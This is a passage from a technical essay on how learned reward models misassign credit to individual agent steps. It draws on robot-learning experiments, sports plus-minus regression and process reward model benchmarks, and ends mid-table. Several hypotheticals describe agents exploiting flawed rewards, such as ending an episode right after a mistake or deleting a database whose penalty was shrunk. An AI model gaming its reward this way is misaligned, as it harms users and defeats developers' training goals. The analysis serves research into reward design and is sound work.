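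Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised success in Feeding from 5.7% to 60.3%, but success in Itch Scratching never reached 2%. In another task, making a simulated robot run, the larger datasets produced a roughly correct learned reward. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the true reward being simple, since it depends almost entirely on speed.

They then varied one condition at a time, starting with distractor features, which are inputs such as joint angles and speeds that do not affect the true reward. In Reacher, removing these features greatly improved the policy, and it did worse the more of them remained. In Feeding, removing them did not help, because the misleading input was the position of the spoon, which does affect the true reward.

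Noise in the judgments made the policies much worse while accuracy on new comparisons stayed high. Tien and colleagues tried judges who gave less weight to early rewards, judges who skipped pairs of bad episodes, and judges who chose the wrong episode 10% of the time. They also tried judges who erred exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. These last judges mislabelled only about 3% of the pairs, yet the resulting policies were far worse than those from a judge who never erred, and a larger dataset seemed to make them even worse. Skalse and colleagues showed that such errors are useful in theory, but only with unlimited comparisons of every possible pair. In Tien and colleagues' experiments, some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

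The closest match to the error-and-repair example is a test in which the researchers hid all information about the food in the Feeding task. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99.0% of the time without this information. With a learned reward, success was 97.3% if the reward model received the food information and 4.0% if it did not. In the second case the robot carried the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. The reward model had shifted credit from the hidden cause to inputs it did receive, including the spoon's position and some joint movements that had no effect on the true reward.

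### Calm water and yellow keys

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid worlds to study what they call reward confusion, in which a reward model credits a feature that merely accompanies the true cause. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while it moves and settles when it stops. Good episodes end with the agent standing still at the goal, so calm water predicts success. A reward model that credits the calm water will reward the agent for stopping anywhere. The other three worlds contain a coincidence that usually holds in training but not in the test. For instance, the agent has to fetch a key that is usually yellow in training.

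With ordinary training, the results varied greatly between runs. In a world where the agent must cross a row of lava, the average return was 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8. The results depended mainly on how often a run learned the coincidence instead of the goal. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti propose choosing the episodes whose ranking would be most informative for the model and ranking them in a single list from best to worst. This raised the average in the lava world to 17.7 and cut the standard deviation to 2.0. It also had the best average in four of the other five worlds, though with five runs per world the statistical evidence is weak. No method solved the sixth task, finding the right door.

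Choosing which episodes to compare can help only if some stored episodes break the coincidence, such as one where an agent stands still in calm water far from the goal. The method also needs fairly consistent judges, because one wrong answer can misplace an episode in the ranking. The researchers kept the noise in the judges' answers low.

### Two attempts at the same task

Language-model developers usually compare attempts at the same task, which removes one important confounder, the difficulty of the task. Suppose agents search the documentation in 80% of attempts at hard tasks and 20% of attempts at easy ones. Whether or not they search, they succeed in 30% of attempts at hard tasks and 90% of attempts at easy ones. With equal numbers of hard and easy attempts, those with a search succeed 42% of the time and those without one 78%. A reward model trained on a pass or fail label for each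 attempt could therefore learn to penalize searching, unless it can infer how hard each task is.

If both episodes in a comparison are attempts at the same task, the task's difficulty adds the same amount to both returns and cancels in R₁ − R₂. GRPO benefits similarly because it compares attempts at one task, and the team terms in the hockey model of Gramacy and colleagues also account for circumstances that teammates share. The cancellation is incomplete if difficulty changes the value of a step. If searching helps on hard tasks but wastes time on easy ones, giving every search the same reward will be wrong for both kinds of task.

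Comparing attempts at the same task does not cancel out the situations that earlier steps created. Two agents may start from the same bug, but by step 20 one may have a working project and the other a broken one. Steps that agents take only in broken projects will then occur mainly in the losing episodes. The error and its repair can both occur within a single task, so this comparison still gives the repair a reward of −1.

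Branching an episode after the error solves this problem, because both branches then contain the error. The branch with the repair has a return of −1 and the branch without it has a return of −3, so judges prefer the one with the repair 88% of the time, and the repair gets a reward of +2. The experiments in *InT* show why it matters that compared branches start from the same situation. A model trained on outcomes might have put much of the blame for the failures in those experiments on the first wrong step, although restarting just before that step helped barely more than continuing after it.

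### Can a model that reads everything adjust?

Defenders of learned step rewards can reply that a language model's input includes the whole episode up to the step it is scoring, so the error isn't hidden. If the reward model identifies every error, the regression can in principle give −3 to the error and +2 to the repair. This works only if some errors go unrepaired. If every error is repaired, the two steps always occur together, and the comparisons determine only their sum of −1. When some errors do go unrepaired, the bias disappears, but the estimate for the repair needs more comparisons. If half the episodes contain a repair, the variance inflation factor is 3, so the estimate needs about three times as many comparisons as it would if errors and repairs were independent.

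But an error can appear in the model's input without the model detecting it. The table shows the reward a linear regression would give the repair if the model detected only some errors, at the same rate whether or not the agent repaired them, and raised no false alarms.

| Share of errors recognised | Learned reward for the repair (true value +2) |
|---|---|
| 0% | −0.40 |
| 27% | −0.29 |
| 50% | −0.12 |
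| 90% | +0.91 |
| 100% | +2.00 |

Even when 90% of errors are detected, the repair gets less than half its true value, because most undetected errors are still in episodes with a repair. The best general-purpose language model in Rahman and colleagues' tests found only about 27% of first mistakes in programming episodes, and a detection rate that low would give the repair a negative reward. Real errors may also be easiest to detect when the agent repairs them, because the repair draws attention to them. If the model detected only repaired errors, detected errors and repairs would again always occur together.

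Tien and colleagues' results on the scratching task also count against the reply. Their reward model's inputs, which included the robot's position and force at the previous moment, were enough to determine whether the robot was scratching properly. The model still failed with more comparisons, a larger network, no distractors and perfect judgments. Performance rose sharply only when the researchers added an input that directly indicated whether the robot had scratched the spot. They suspect that the network learned simple correlations involving a few inputs instead of a true cause that combined many.

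These small networks started with no knowledge of the world, whereas a language model has been trained on many descriptions of people finding and fixing mistakes. It may therefore score a repair sensibly even before it is trained on comparisons. Uesato and colleagues' reward model was trained only on final answers, yet it apparently learned to check individual lines. This is good evidence for the argument in grade-school mathematics, where mistakes are fairly easy to spot, but much weaker evidence for it in long programming tasks, where language models miss most mistakes.

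Access to the history can also make a misplaced penalty harder to detect. The model can respond to an error by lowering the scores of the steps after it instead of the error's own score. A penalty of 0.3 on each of the next ten steps gives the same total as a penalty of 3 on the error, as long as every episode in the data continues for at least ten more steps. An agent trained on those scores could avoid most of the penalty by ending the episode right after the mistake.

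## Do penalties and priors correct the errors or hide them?

Sports analysts now rarely use regression without a penalty on large ratings, which Jacobs describes as standard in basketball. The penalty makes estimates less sensitive to noise, but when two steps almost always occur together, it also largely determines how the credit is divided between them.

### Ridge and lasso

Ordinary regression picks the rewards w₁, w₂, … that fit the data best. Ridge and lasso each add a cost for large rewards:

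ridge: minimize misfit + λ × (w₁² + w₂² + …)

lasso: minimize misfit + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

For score margins, the misfit is the sum of squared prediction errors. For episode comparisons, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the judges' choices. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. When λ is zero, both formulas reduce to ordinary regression, and as λ grows, all the rewards approach zero.

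Suppose again that every episode contains either both step A (reproducing the bug, worth +2) and step B (rewriting the whole file, worth −1) or neither. Any two rewards that add up to 1 fit the comparisons equally well, so a light penalty only determines which of these pairs the model learns.

| Rewards for A and B | Ridge cost (squares) | Lasso cost (absolute values) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and −1 (true) | 5 | 3 |
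| 5 and −4 | 41 | 9 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Ridge gives each step 0.5. Under lasso, every split without a negative reward has the same penalty, so the result depends on the software. Neither method recovers the true rewards, (5, −4), which would discourage rewriting files but have the largest penalty. Ridge's equal split encourages rewriting instead. Ridge also misassigns credit when an error worth −3 always occurs with a repair worth +2, giving each −0.5.

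In Bayesian terms, ridge corresponds to a normal prior centred on zero, and lasso to a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero. Under the ridge prior, (0.5, 0.5) is more likely than (2, −1) before seeing any data.

### A smaller error with the wrong sign

If the steps occasionally occur apart, the data partly determine the split. The next table shows the effect of increasingly strong ridge penalties in a linear regression for the earlier case, where A and B have a correlation of 0.99. The typical error is the root-mean-square error.

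| Penalty's effect on the sum of A and B | Average estimate for A | Average estimate for B | Typical error for B | Chance that B looks good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | −1.00 | 1.42 | 24% |
| Shrinks it by 0.5% | 1.25 | −0.25 | 1.03 | 36% |
| Shrinks it by 1% | 0.99 | 0.00 | 1.11 | 50% |
| Shrinks it by 5% | 0.61 | 0.34 | 1.35 | 99% |

Every penalty in the table makes the estimate for B more accurate on average but also more likely to have the wrong sign. This happens because ridge shrinks estimates most where the data are least informative, as *Regularized Adjusted Plus-Minus Models for Evaluating and Scouting Football (Soccer) Players* (2024) also points out. Few episodes reveal the difference between A and B, so a penalty that reduces their sum by 1% cuts the difference from 3 to about 1.

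If the true values had been 0.6 and 0.4, the same penalties would have helped in both respects. The chance of a wrong sign for B would have fallen from 39% to almost nothing. Ridge therefore works well if steps that occur together have similar values, but these data contain little information about whether they do.

### Better predictions from the same line-ups

Sill (2010), in *Improved NBA Adjusted +/- Using Regularization and Out-of-Sample Testing*, argued for ridge regression in basketball by testing its predictions on held-out games. Sill fitted player ratings to games up to February 2009, then used those ratings and the record of who actually played to predict the final margins of games in March and April.

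| Method | Seasons of data | Typical error in points | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average home advantage only | – | 12.58 | 0% |
| Ordinary regression | 1 | 12.76 | less than 0% |
| Ordinary regression | 3 | 12.01 | 8.8% |
| Ridge | 1 | 11.54 | 15.9% |
| Ridge | 3 | 11.47 | 16.9% |

With one season of data, ordinary regression did worse than always predicting that the home team would win by 3.6 points. Sill thinks this is partly due to collinearity but more to overfitting, in which a model with hundreds of ratings fits the noise in its data.

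Ridge reduces overfitting by shrinking estimates most for players with few possessions. If all the other players' ratings were known, ridge would multiply a player's estimate by n/(n + λ), where n is the number of possessions played. With one season of data, Sill's best λ was 2,000. At that value, a substitute who looks 20 points better than average over 200 possessions would be rated +1.8, while a regular who looks 5 points better over 5,000 possessions would be rated +3.6.

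The penalty also changed how players ranked. Steve Blake rose from the 22nd percentile to the 73rd, and Delonte West from the 38th to the 87th. Sill's test cannot show whether either change was right, because it only checks sums of ratings over the ten players on the court.

Such a test can miss a wrong split of credit between two players even if they sometimes play without each other. With a correlation of 0.99, only one episode in 200 contains one step without the other, so rewards of 0.5 for both A and B still account for about 96% of the variation in returns that the true rewards explain. New episodes of the same kind would barely expose the mistake. Sill's test is slightly harder to pass because it begins just after the trade deadline, when some players have new teammates.

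### Most of the league at zero

Hockey data contain less information for a regression to use. In the data that Gramacy and colleagues used, only about 27,000 of more than a million possible pairs of players were ever on the ice for the same goal. Ordinary logistic regression ran for half an hour and produced numerical errors. Adding players to the model one at a time took hours and found three who mattered.

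The researchers therefore put a lasso penalty on the players and a ridge penalty on the teams. Only about 90 players had nonzero ratings. Pavel Datsyuk of Detroit had by far the highest. Roberto Luongo, the Vancouver goalkeeper, had the second-best raw plus-minus in the league but a rating of exactly zero, which suggests that his results differed little from those of his backups.

Evgeni Malkin and Vincent Lecavalier, who each earned $10 million in 2010–11, and Duncan Keith, who earned $9 million, also got zero. Gramacy and colleagues conclude that some of the highest-paid players do not contribute enough to justify their cost. The zeros don't fully support that conclusion, because lasso returns zero whenever the evidence for a player is too weak to outweigh the penalty. The researchers also note that when two players are always on the ice together, lasso often gives one of them a zero.

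Adding team effects sent many more players' ratings to zero. Sidney Crosby's rating dropped and Zdeno Chara's fell to zero, while the goalkeeper Dwayne Roloson's went from zero to clearly positive because he had played for four weak teams. This is partly a fair correction, since the ratings now compare players with their own teammates. But the penalty on player effects is also much stronger than the penalty on team effects. Suppose a team's log-odds of scoring are 0.1 higher than average, close to the estimates for Chicago and Pittsburgh. Attributing this to the team adds about 0.005 to the quantity the regression minimizes. Spreading it over five players adds about 1.5, or 300 times as much. If both explanations fit the data equally well, the regression therefore attributes the difference to the team.

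### Ratings that change with the penalty

In the same study, the ratings depend heavily on λ. With a very light penalty, 98% of players have non-zero ratings and several rank above Datsyuk. At an average penalty of 4, Datsyuk ranks first and 36% of players have non-zero ratings. Michel Ouellet, who played relatively little, ranks among the league's best until the penalty reaches about 10, when his rating drops to zero. Gramacy and colleagues chose 15, roughly the smallest value that removed such players from the top. A fuller Bayesian analysis that estimated the penalty from the data gave a similar value.

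Macdonald calculated λ four ways for each hockey model and used the largest value. Some pairs of players changed order, with one player going from a full goal per 60 minutes ahead of the other to half a goal behind. The basketball-statistics site Squared2020 treats any λ from 500 to 5,000 as acceptable for a single season. The Stanford course notes *STATS 50 Regularized Adjusted Plus Minus* therefore insist that anyone who reports such ratings should also report λ.

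Analysts often judge a penalty partly by whether the familiar stars rank highest. Macdonald, for example, remarks that ridge regression brings Datsyuk's power-play rating into line with most people's intuition. This is a sensible check, but an analyst who uses it to choose λ can't then cite the stars' high ratings as evidence that the method works.

Kharrat, López Peña and McHale (2017), in *Plus-Minus Player Ratings for Soccer*, note that ridge gives identical ratings to players who always appear together, such as two central defenders, whereas lasso tends to pick one and ignore the other. They call the equal split desirable and intuitively correct. It is a sensible way to share credit for past matches, but a club that wants to sell one of the defenders can't use it to decide which one to keep.

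### Rare players and rare steps

Ridge regression pulls the ratings of little-used players towards the average, but coaches usually have a reason for not using them. *Dummy RAPM* (Watts, Pipping-Gamón and Wyner, 2026) studied players who averaged under 10 minutes per appearance, using data from 16 basketball seasons. Analysts sometimes drop such players from the regression, which amounts to rating them as exactly average. Home teams with one of these players on the court did 1.59 points per 100 possessions worse than expected from the other players' ratings, and away teams did 0.82 points worse.

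Recording how many such players each side had on the court improved predictions in 13 of the 16 seasons, but it only reduced the typical error from 12.90 to 12.86 points per game. Watts and colleagues caution that injuries and the state of the game also affect when these players come on, so the gap does not measure their ability alone.

Damoulaki, Ntzoufras and Pelechrinis (2024), in *Lasso Multinomial Performance Indicators for in-play Basketball Data*, found the opposite problem. Players with under 200 minutes all season took all of the top 20 places in their ridge ratings for 2021–22, but only 20% of those places with lasso. A software setting may explain the ridge result. Many programs rescale every player's column of data to the same variance before applying the penalty, which makes the penalty lighter for players who seldom appear. *Lecture 5*, from the same basketball course as *Lecture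 4*, warns students to turn this setting off for that reason.

Shrinking a reward model's estimates towards zero is most dangerous when a step is rare and very harmful. Suppose deleting a database should score −10 but occurs in only 20 training episodes. With a λ of 100, the shrinkage factor n/(n + λ) is one sixth, so the deletion scores about −1.7. An agent might then delete a database for a small convenience.

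### Precise estimates of an arbitrary split

Penalized ratings can also look more certain than they are. In *Lecture 5*, ridge lowers Shai Gilgeous-Alexander's rating for the 2024–25 basketball season from +10.3 to +3.6. The lecture then measures uncertainty with the bootstrap, refitting the model to 500 random resamples of the data. Gilgeous-Alexander ranks first in only 58 of them, and the 95% interval for his rank runs from 1st to about 51st.

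The bootstrap is a useful warning about noise, but it misses the uncertainty that comes from collinearity. If two players always played together, ridge would give them identical ratings in every resample, so the bootstrap would show a difference of zero with no uncertainty. A full Bayesian analysis avoids this by keeping every combination of ratings that the prior and the data allow. With the prior that corresponds to Sill's λ of 2,000, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −9 to +9 points, the same width as under the prior alone.

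### Stable ratings and relevant ones

Analysts often defend penalized ratings by showing that they change less from year to year. Macdonald found this for attacking ratings, both at even strength and on the power play. For short-handed defence, ridge ratings based on shots were more consistent than ordinary regression ratings, but those based on goals were not.

Franks, D'Amour and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-Analytics*, separate this kind of consistency from the ability to tell players apart:

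discrimination = 1 − (variance due to chance) / (variance between players in one season)

stability = 1 − (variance of the same player between seasons) / (total variance)

Both variances in the stability formula leave out chance. A perfect score on either measure is 1. In basketball, three-point percentage scored worst on both, and chance accounts for more than half of the differences between players in a season. Franks and colleagues pulled each season's figure towards the player's career average, which improved both scores even though it biased every estimate. Some of the gain in stability is automatic, because pulling a player's seasons towards the same average makes them more alike.

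They also give the example of the postcode of a player's birthplace, which would be perfectly stable and discriminating but doesn't measure the player's value. Ridge would likewise return 0.5 for A and 0.5 for B on every new batch of similar episodes, but that stability doesn't show that equal credit is correct.

### Defaults that contain information

Zero is not the only possible default. An informative prior pulls each estimate towards a value m that comes from other evidence:

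penalty = λ × [(w₁ − m₁)² + (w₂ − m₂)² + …]

Suppose a reviewer guesses that A is worth 1 and B is worth −1, and the two steps always occur together. The guesses add to 0, but the comparisons show the sum is 1, so a light penalty adds 0.5 to each and gives 1.5 and −0.5. Both signs are now right. If the reviewer had guessed −1 and 1 instead, the result would be −0.5 and 1.5. The comparisons correct the sum in both cases, but the gap between A and B remains what the reviewer assumed, however many comparisons of this kind the judges make.

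Rosenbaum combined two kinds of evidence in a similar way in 2004:

overall rating = a × (regression rating) + (1 − a) × (statistical rating)

The statistical rating comes from a second regression, which predicts players' regression ratings from their points, rebounds, steals, minutes and other game statistics. The weight a on the regression rating minimizes the standard error of the combined rating, but has to stay between 10% and 90%. If the errors were independent, with a standard error of 5 points for the regression rating and 2.5 for the statistical rating, a would be 20%. A player with a regression rating of +10 and a statistical rating of +1 would then get a combined rating of +2.8.

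The blend removed most of the surprising names from the top 20. Rosenbaum had to assume how much the game statistics miss, and chose 15% of a player's true contribution. The statistics could miss much more for a defender whose main skill is discouraging shots. The blend would then lower that player's rating, especially if the player had few minutes.

Later basketball ratings, such as ESPN's RPM and FiveThirtyEight's RAPTOR, also use game statistics to set defaults for individual players. In football, *Augmenting Adjusted Plus-Minus in Soccer with FIFA Ratings* takes its defaults from a video game's player ratings. According to Damoulaki and colleagues, combining these ratings with plus-minus predicts better than using either alone.

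The choice of evidence matters because the sources disagree. In *Revisiting player contributions in regularized adjusted plus-minus models*, Grassetti, Lambardi di San Miniato and Mameli (2026) found that their regression ratings for 2022–23 correlated at only 0.46 to 0.49 with three popular ratings built from game statistics. They also found that an ordinary normal prior and one that allows no negative ratings predicted almost equally well. The second prior does little harm in basketball, because only differences between ratings matter. Applied to steps, it would rule out the true value of B, which is negative.

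Petridis and Pelechrinis (2026), in *Lineup Regularized Adjusted Plus-Minus (L-RAPM)*, pull each basketball line-up's rating towards the sum of its players' ratings from the previous season. A team uses more than 600 line-ups in a season, and the average one plays only about 17 possessions in attack and 17 in defence. Players without a previous season all start at −1 in both attack and defence, so even an outstanding newcomer initially lowers the forecast for every line-up that includes him.

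The method beat raw line-up ratings, especially for line-ups with little playing time. For line-ups that had never played before, its errors were about 5% smaller than those from predicting the league average. Unseen line-ups test individual credit better than Sill's games do, because they combine players in new ways, so errors in dividing credit between teammates are less likely to cancel out. But the league average is an easy forecast to beat, so the result shows only that the player ratings contain some useful information.

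### What plays this role in a reward model

Reward models rarely have a separate number for each type of step, so developers usually apply penalties elsewhere, most commonly to the network's weights through a ridge penalty called weight decay. Its effect on credit depends on how the network represents each step. Suppose only the last layer learns, and it scores a step by a weighted sum of that step's features. If A and B always occur together and their features are equally large, light weight decay gives each step 0.5. If A's features are twice as large as B's and do not overlap with them, it gives A 0.8 and B 0.2. A step's credit therefore depends partly on the size of its features, which is unrelated to the judges' opinion of the step.

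Removing the penalty does not remove this default. If the last layer's weights all start at zero, training without the penalty produces the same split, because each update changes only the combination of A and B that the comparisons reveal.

Early stopping, which ends training when predictions on held-out data stop improving, has a similar effect. In a linear regression with a correlation of 0.99, the model learns the sum of the rewards for A and B 199 times as fast as the difference between them. When it has learned 99% of the sum, it has learned about 2% of the difference, and the rewards are about 0.53 and 0.46. By then held-out predictions have almost stopped improving, so a developer could easily stop there.

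Developers can also penalize the reward model's outputs directly. A penalty on an episode's total reward does not affect how that total is divided among the steps. A squared penalty on each step's reward encourages the model to spread blame across steps, because ten step rewards of −0.3 give a total penalty of 0.9, while a single reward of −3 for the actual error gives a penalty of 9. An absolute-value penalty is 3 in both cases.

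Ensembles, which average several reward models, can reveal an arbitrary split if their members start from different initial weights and divide the reward differently. Members that share a strong penalty will all settle on 0.5 and 0.5, and their agreement will look like confidence. Christiano and colleagues used both an ensemble and weight decay in 2017 and tested removing each, but they compared the resulting policies, not the rewards for individual frames.

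None of the reward-model studies cited here isolates the effect of weight decay, output penalties, early stopping or ensembles on step credit, so the size of these effects in large reward models is unclear. The closest measurement comes from Jia, Fang and colleagues, who found that their softmax temperature changed how well a model located errors, but the temperature is part of the rule for combining scores, not one of these four methods.

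The pretrained language model inside a reward model probably matters more than any of these penalties, because it works like an informative prior. If other comparisons show that judges dislike needlessly large changes, a reward model that represents rewriting a file as such a change will lower its score for B, even if B never occurs without A. The best evidence that such a prior can help assign credit correctly is Uesato and colleagues' reward model, which learned to check individual lines despite being trained only on final answers. But the prior can also lead a reward model to score a harmful step highly, such as deleting a large directory when the disk is full. If that step always occurs alongside useful ones, comparisons of whole episodes will not correct the mistake.

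## Do wrong step rewards produce a worse policy?

A wrong step reward is harmful only if it changes what the policy does. In the earlier example, ridge regression gives 0.5 to both step A (reproducing the bug, worth +2) and step B (rewriting the whole file, worth −1), so A's reward is 1.5 too low and B's is 1.5 too high. These errors cancel in every training episode, but they stop cancelling once the agent does one step more often than the other.

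### Errors that stop cancelling

| What the agent does | Learned return | True return | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A alone | 0.5 | 2 | −1.5 |
| B alone | 0.5 | −1 | +1.5 |
| A once, B five times | 3 | −3 | +6 |

If the agent can take each step only once, it maximizes the learned return by both reproducing the bug and rewriting the file. Its true return is then 1, which matches the best training episodes. The wrong rewards keep it from reaching 2, but they don't make it worse than before. The damage is greater if the agent can rewrite files repeatedly, because each rewrite adds 0.5 to the learned return and subtracts 1 from the true return. It is also greater on tasks where the agent can't reproduce the bug, because rewriting the file still has a higher learned return than doing nothing.

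If each type of step has one reward, the general rule is

error in the estimated improvement = sum over step types of (error in the reward) × (change in how often the policy takes the step)

The sum is zero if A and B become more common by the same amount. But training makes steps with high learned rewards more common, and overrated steps are more likely than others to have high learned rewards. Suppose ten steps are equally good and each learned reward has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest-scoring step is then overrated by 0.77 on average, or by 1.25 if there are 100 steps. Choosing an overrated step does no harm when all the steps are equally good, but a bad step will also score highest if its error is large enough.

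The size of an error is a poor guide to the damage, as the badly wrong but harmless rewards of 5 and −4 showed.

### Locating errors and choosing answers

ProcessBench is a standard test of whether a reward model's step scores are right. It contains solutions to grade-school through olympiad-level mathematics problems, and people have marked the first error in each solution that has one. A reward model's F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on solutions with errors and its accuracy on solutions without them, so a model that detects no errors scores zero.

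Jia, Fang and colleagues trained a reward model to find an attempt's weakest step and compared it with five others built on the same 7-billion-parameter language model. Math-Shepherd, SCAN and OmegaPRM learn from replays. PQM learns to rank steps by their estimated Q-values, and ImplicitPRM, like iStar, uses sums of log-probability ratios. The researchers also ran a best-of-N test, in which each reward model picked one answer from 8, 32 or 64 attempts at each of 500 competition problems. Three different language models wrote the attempts, and the table gives the average over the nine combinations of language model and number of attempts.

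| Reward model | Error location (F1) | Best-of-N accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 40.2 | 55.2% |
| PQM | 38.1 | 52.0% |
| ImplicitPRM | 32.5 | 49.6% |
| OmegaPRM | 30.8 | 46.1% |
| SCAN | 29.1 | 54.2% |
| Math-Shepherd | 27.8 | 53.8% |
| Majority vote, no reward model | – | 50.2% |

The weakest-link model comes first on both tests, but the rankings of the other five have little in common. Math-Shepherd is the worst at locating errors and the third best at choosing answers. The rank correlation across all six models is 0.14, though six is too few for a reliable estimate.

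A likely explanation for the mismatch is that choosing an answer requires only a good score for the whole solution. A reward model that always places the error two steps late would get every flawed solution wrong on ProcessBench, but it could still reject all of them in favour of sound ones. Replay-trained models also learn to predict whether an attempt will succeed, which is closer to what best-of-N requires. The difficulty of the problems does not explain the mismatch, because one of the four parts of ProcessBench draws on the same collection of competition problems as the best-of-N test, and Math-Shepherd comes last on that part too.

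Jia, Fang and colleagues suspect that their model chooses well because it detects actual mistakes instead of relying on misleading shortcuts, but they have not tested this. The model also locates errors poorly on hard problems, with an F1 score of 19.9 on the hardest set compared with 65.7 on grade-school problems.

Best-of-N puts much less optimization pressure on a reward model than training a policy does, because it only selects among answers that a language model has already written. It can still expose the reward model's errors. On attempts by the weakest of the three language models, ImplicitPRM's accuracy fell from 19.0% with 8 attempts to 17.6% with 64, while majority voting improved from 18.2% to 22.8%. Math-Shepherd improved from 24.6% to 33.2% on the same attempts, so a low F1 did not predict which reward model would get worse with more attempts.

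All six reward models learned from labels that marked each final answer right or wrong, not from comparisons of episodes. A similar table for reward models trained on comparisons of long agent episodes would be more relevant, but a search found none.

### Where the blame falls

*My FAULT* examined credit that comes directly from outcomes, without a learned reward model. It used a language model to mark the decisive error in each of 300 failed attempts at household tasks in ALFWorld, then checked how heavily different training methods had penalized that step. With GRPO, which gives every step in an attempt the same credit, the ranking of steps was close to random. GiGPO, a variant that also compares attempts when they pass through the same situation, put its heaviest penalty on the marked step in 21 of the 300 attempts, compared with about 10 expected from picking one of the 30 steps in each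 attempt at random. GiGPO's heaviest penalty usually came several steps after the error.

The paper's own method has the agent diagnose its mistakes after each attempt and quote exact text from each faulty step as evidence. It put the heaviest penalty on the marked step 82 times. That is much better, but the method still missed the marked step in nearly three quarters of attempts. Some of these misses may come from mistakes in the judge's marks, since language models often mislocate errors. Such mistakes would make every method look closer to random.

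In *FORKGRPO*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured something similar in a diffusion language model, which starts with blanks and fills them in. They stopped its solutions to grade-school problems at three points and generated eight continuations from each. If more continuations succeeded after a segment than before it, the segment had helped. Between 8% and 38% of the segments in failed solutions had helped, depending on the training step and the segment's position, while 1% to 5% of the segments in successful solutions had done harm. GRPO would have given all of these segments credit with the wrong sign.

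Estimates from eight continuations are noisy. They agreed with estimates from 32 continuations on the direction of the change 92.3% of the time, so noise could account for much of the 1% to 5%. Noise is less likely to explain the upper end of the range for failed solutions.

Comparing attempts from the point where they diverge can also blame the wrong step. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) builds such pairs for customer-service agents and checks them against a benchmark's record of which actions were correct. It discards pairs in which the preferred attempt had already gone wrong before the split or the rejected action was correct. These made up 57% of the candidate pairs in retail, 26% in airline tasks, 14% in telecoms and 12% in banking.

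### Uniform credit and learned errors

The harm from credit with the wrong sign depends on its source, because uniform credit and a learned step reward go wrong in different ways. Suppose an agent succeeds in 40% of its attempts at a task, and a good first step raises this to 50%. Uniform credit gives every step the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) minus the average of 0.4, so the good step gets +0.6 after a success and −0.4 after a failure. Its credit has the wrong sign half the time but averages +0.1, which is the step's advantage.

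The same averaging means that training still makes a repair more likely after an error. The repair may get negative credit because attempts with an error usually fail, but the alternatives in that situation get even more negative credit. This works because the agent chooses at random between the repair and the alternatives, and training compares choices made in the same situation.

An error in a learned step reward recurs in every episode that contains the misjudged step. If the reward model gives repairs −1, for example, each new attempt with a repair gets the same wrong penalty, and further training makes the agent avoid repairs more reliably. New attempts help only if developers also use them to correct the reward model.

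Uniform credit requires averaging over many attempts. In the example, the standard error falls to 0.05 after about 100 attempts with the step. If the step raised the success rate by only one percentage point, a similarly clear result would take about 10,000 attempts. Single steps tend to matter less in longer episodes, so we should expect uniform credit to do more harm there.

The results broadly fit this expectation. Jia, Zhou and colleagues did five short training runs per method. Adding branching to ordinary training raised accuracy on grade-school problems from 88.8% to 89.7%, and crediting each segment separately raised it to 90.3%. The wrong signs were common, but correcting them added only 0.6 percentage points on these short, 256-token solutions.

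Agents gained more from separate credit. *PTGPO* (2026) merges an agent's attempts into a tree and credits steps according to how the attempts that share a situation turn out. Without this step credit, its score fell by 19.8 points in ALFWorld, 17.5 in WebShop and 11.3 in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. *My FAULT* compared its method with GiGPO, using the same starting model, and found that its advantage shrank as the limit on episode length fell. Its method scored 10.4 points higher in ALFWorld, with at most 30 steps, and 5.0 points higher in WebShop, with at most 15, but 2.7 points lower on search questions with at most four.

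Placing blame more accurately may not explain all of that advantage. The diagnoses also distinguish between attempts within a group when all of them fail or all succeed, so *My FAULT* could use 95% of its groups, compared with 72% for GiGPO. In WebShop, it also used a graded reward that gave credit for partly correct purchases, which the methods it was compared with did not.

### The 6.5-point loss from pairing whole episodes

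*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) advises developers to build preference pairs from single steps and warns that pairing whole episodes lowers the success rate by about 6.5%. It attributes the figure to the method for training web agents in *TGPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025).

TGPO had a success rate of 78.6% on a set of Chinese shopping tasks, compared with 72.1% for a DPO baseline. This 6.5-point gap does not support the claim that pairing whole episodes lowers the success rate, because the DPO baseline also used step-level annotations. TGPO differed in giving more weight to decisions where the available actions had very different scores.

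Another comparison in the same paper comes closer to answering the question. Chen, Zhao and colleagues trained two versions with KTO, a method that labels single examples as good or bad instead of pairing them. In the first, they gave every step the label of its whole episode. In the second, KTO-Tree, they merged matching situations from different attempts and derived a separate label for each step.

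| Success rate | 300 tasks on real websites | 50 Chinese shopping tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.8% | 36.7% |
| KTO, one label per episode | 27.1% | 72.9% |
| KTO-Tree, separate labels per step | 34.4% | 77.6% |

Separate labels were better by 7.3 points on the websites and 4.7 points on the shopping tasks. The website result has a standard error of nearly 4 points if it comes from a single pass over the 300 tasks, and the shopping result is a difference of only two or three tasks out of 50. Still, training on whole-episode labels led to almost no improvement on the websites, while it produced most of the improvement on the shopping tasks.

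Contradictory labels are a plausible reason. When the same action in the same situation appears in both a success and a failure, whole-episode labels mark it good once and bad once. Chen, Zhao and colleagues found such conflicts in 38.7% of the website data and 27.0% of the shopping data. With a fixed set of episodes, the agent can't average out the conflicts by making new attempts. This is good evidence that uniform labels can waste data, but it doesn't measure the harm from a learned step reward, because KTO trains the policy directly.

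The clearest evidence that wrong step rewards produce a worse policy still comes from Tien and colleagues, whose robots often failed even though the reward models ranked new episodes accurately.

### Benchmarks that need no reward

Other experiments seem to show that even completely wrong rewards do little harm. They use offline training, in which the policy learns only from a fixed set of episodes. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) replaced every reward in popular offline datasets with the same number, either the dataset's average reward or zero. The table shows the true performance of the resulting policies (higher is better).

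| Task and source of the episodes | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere |
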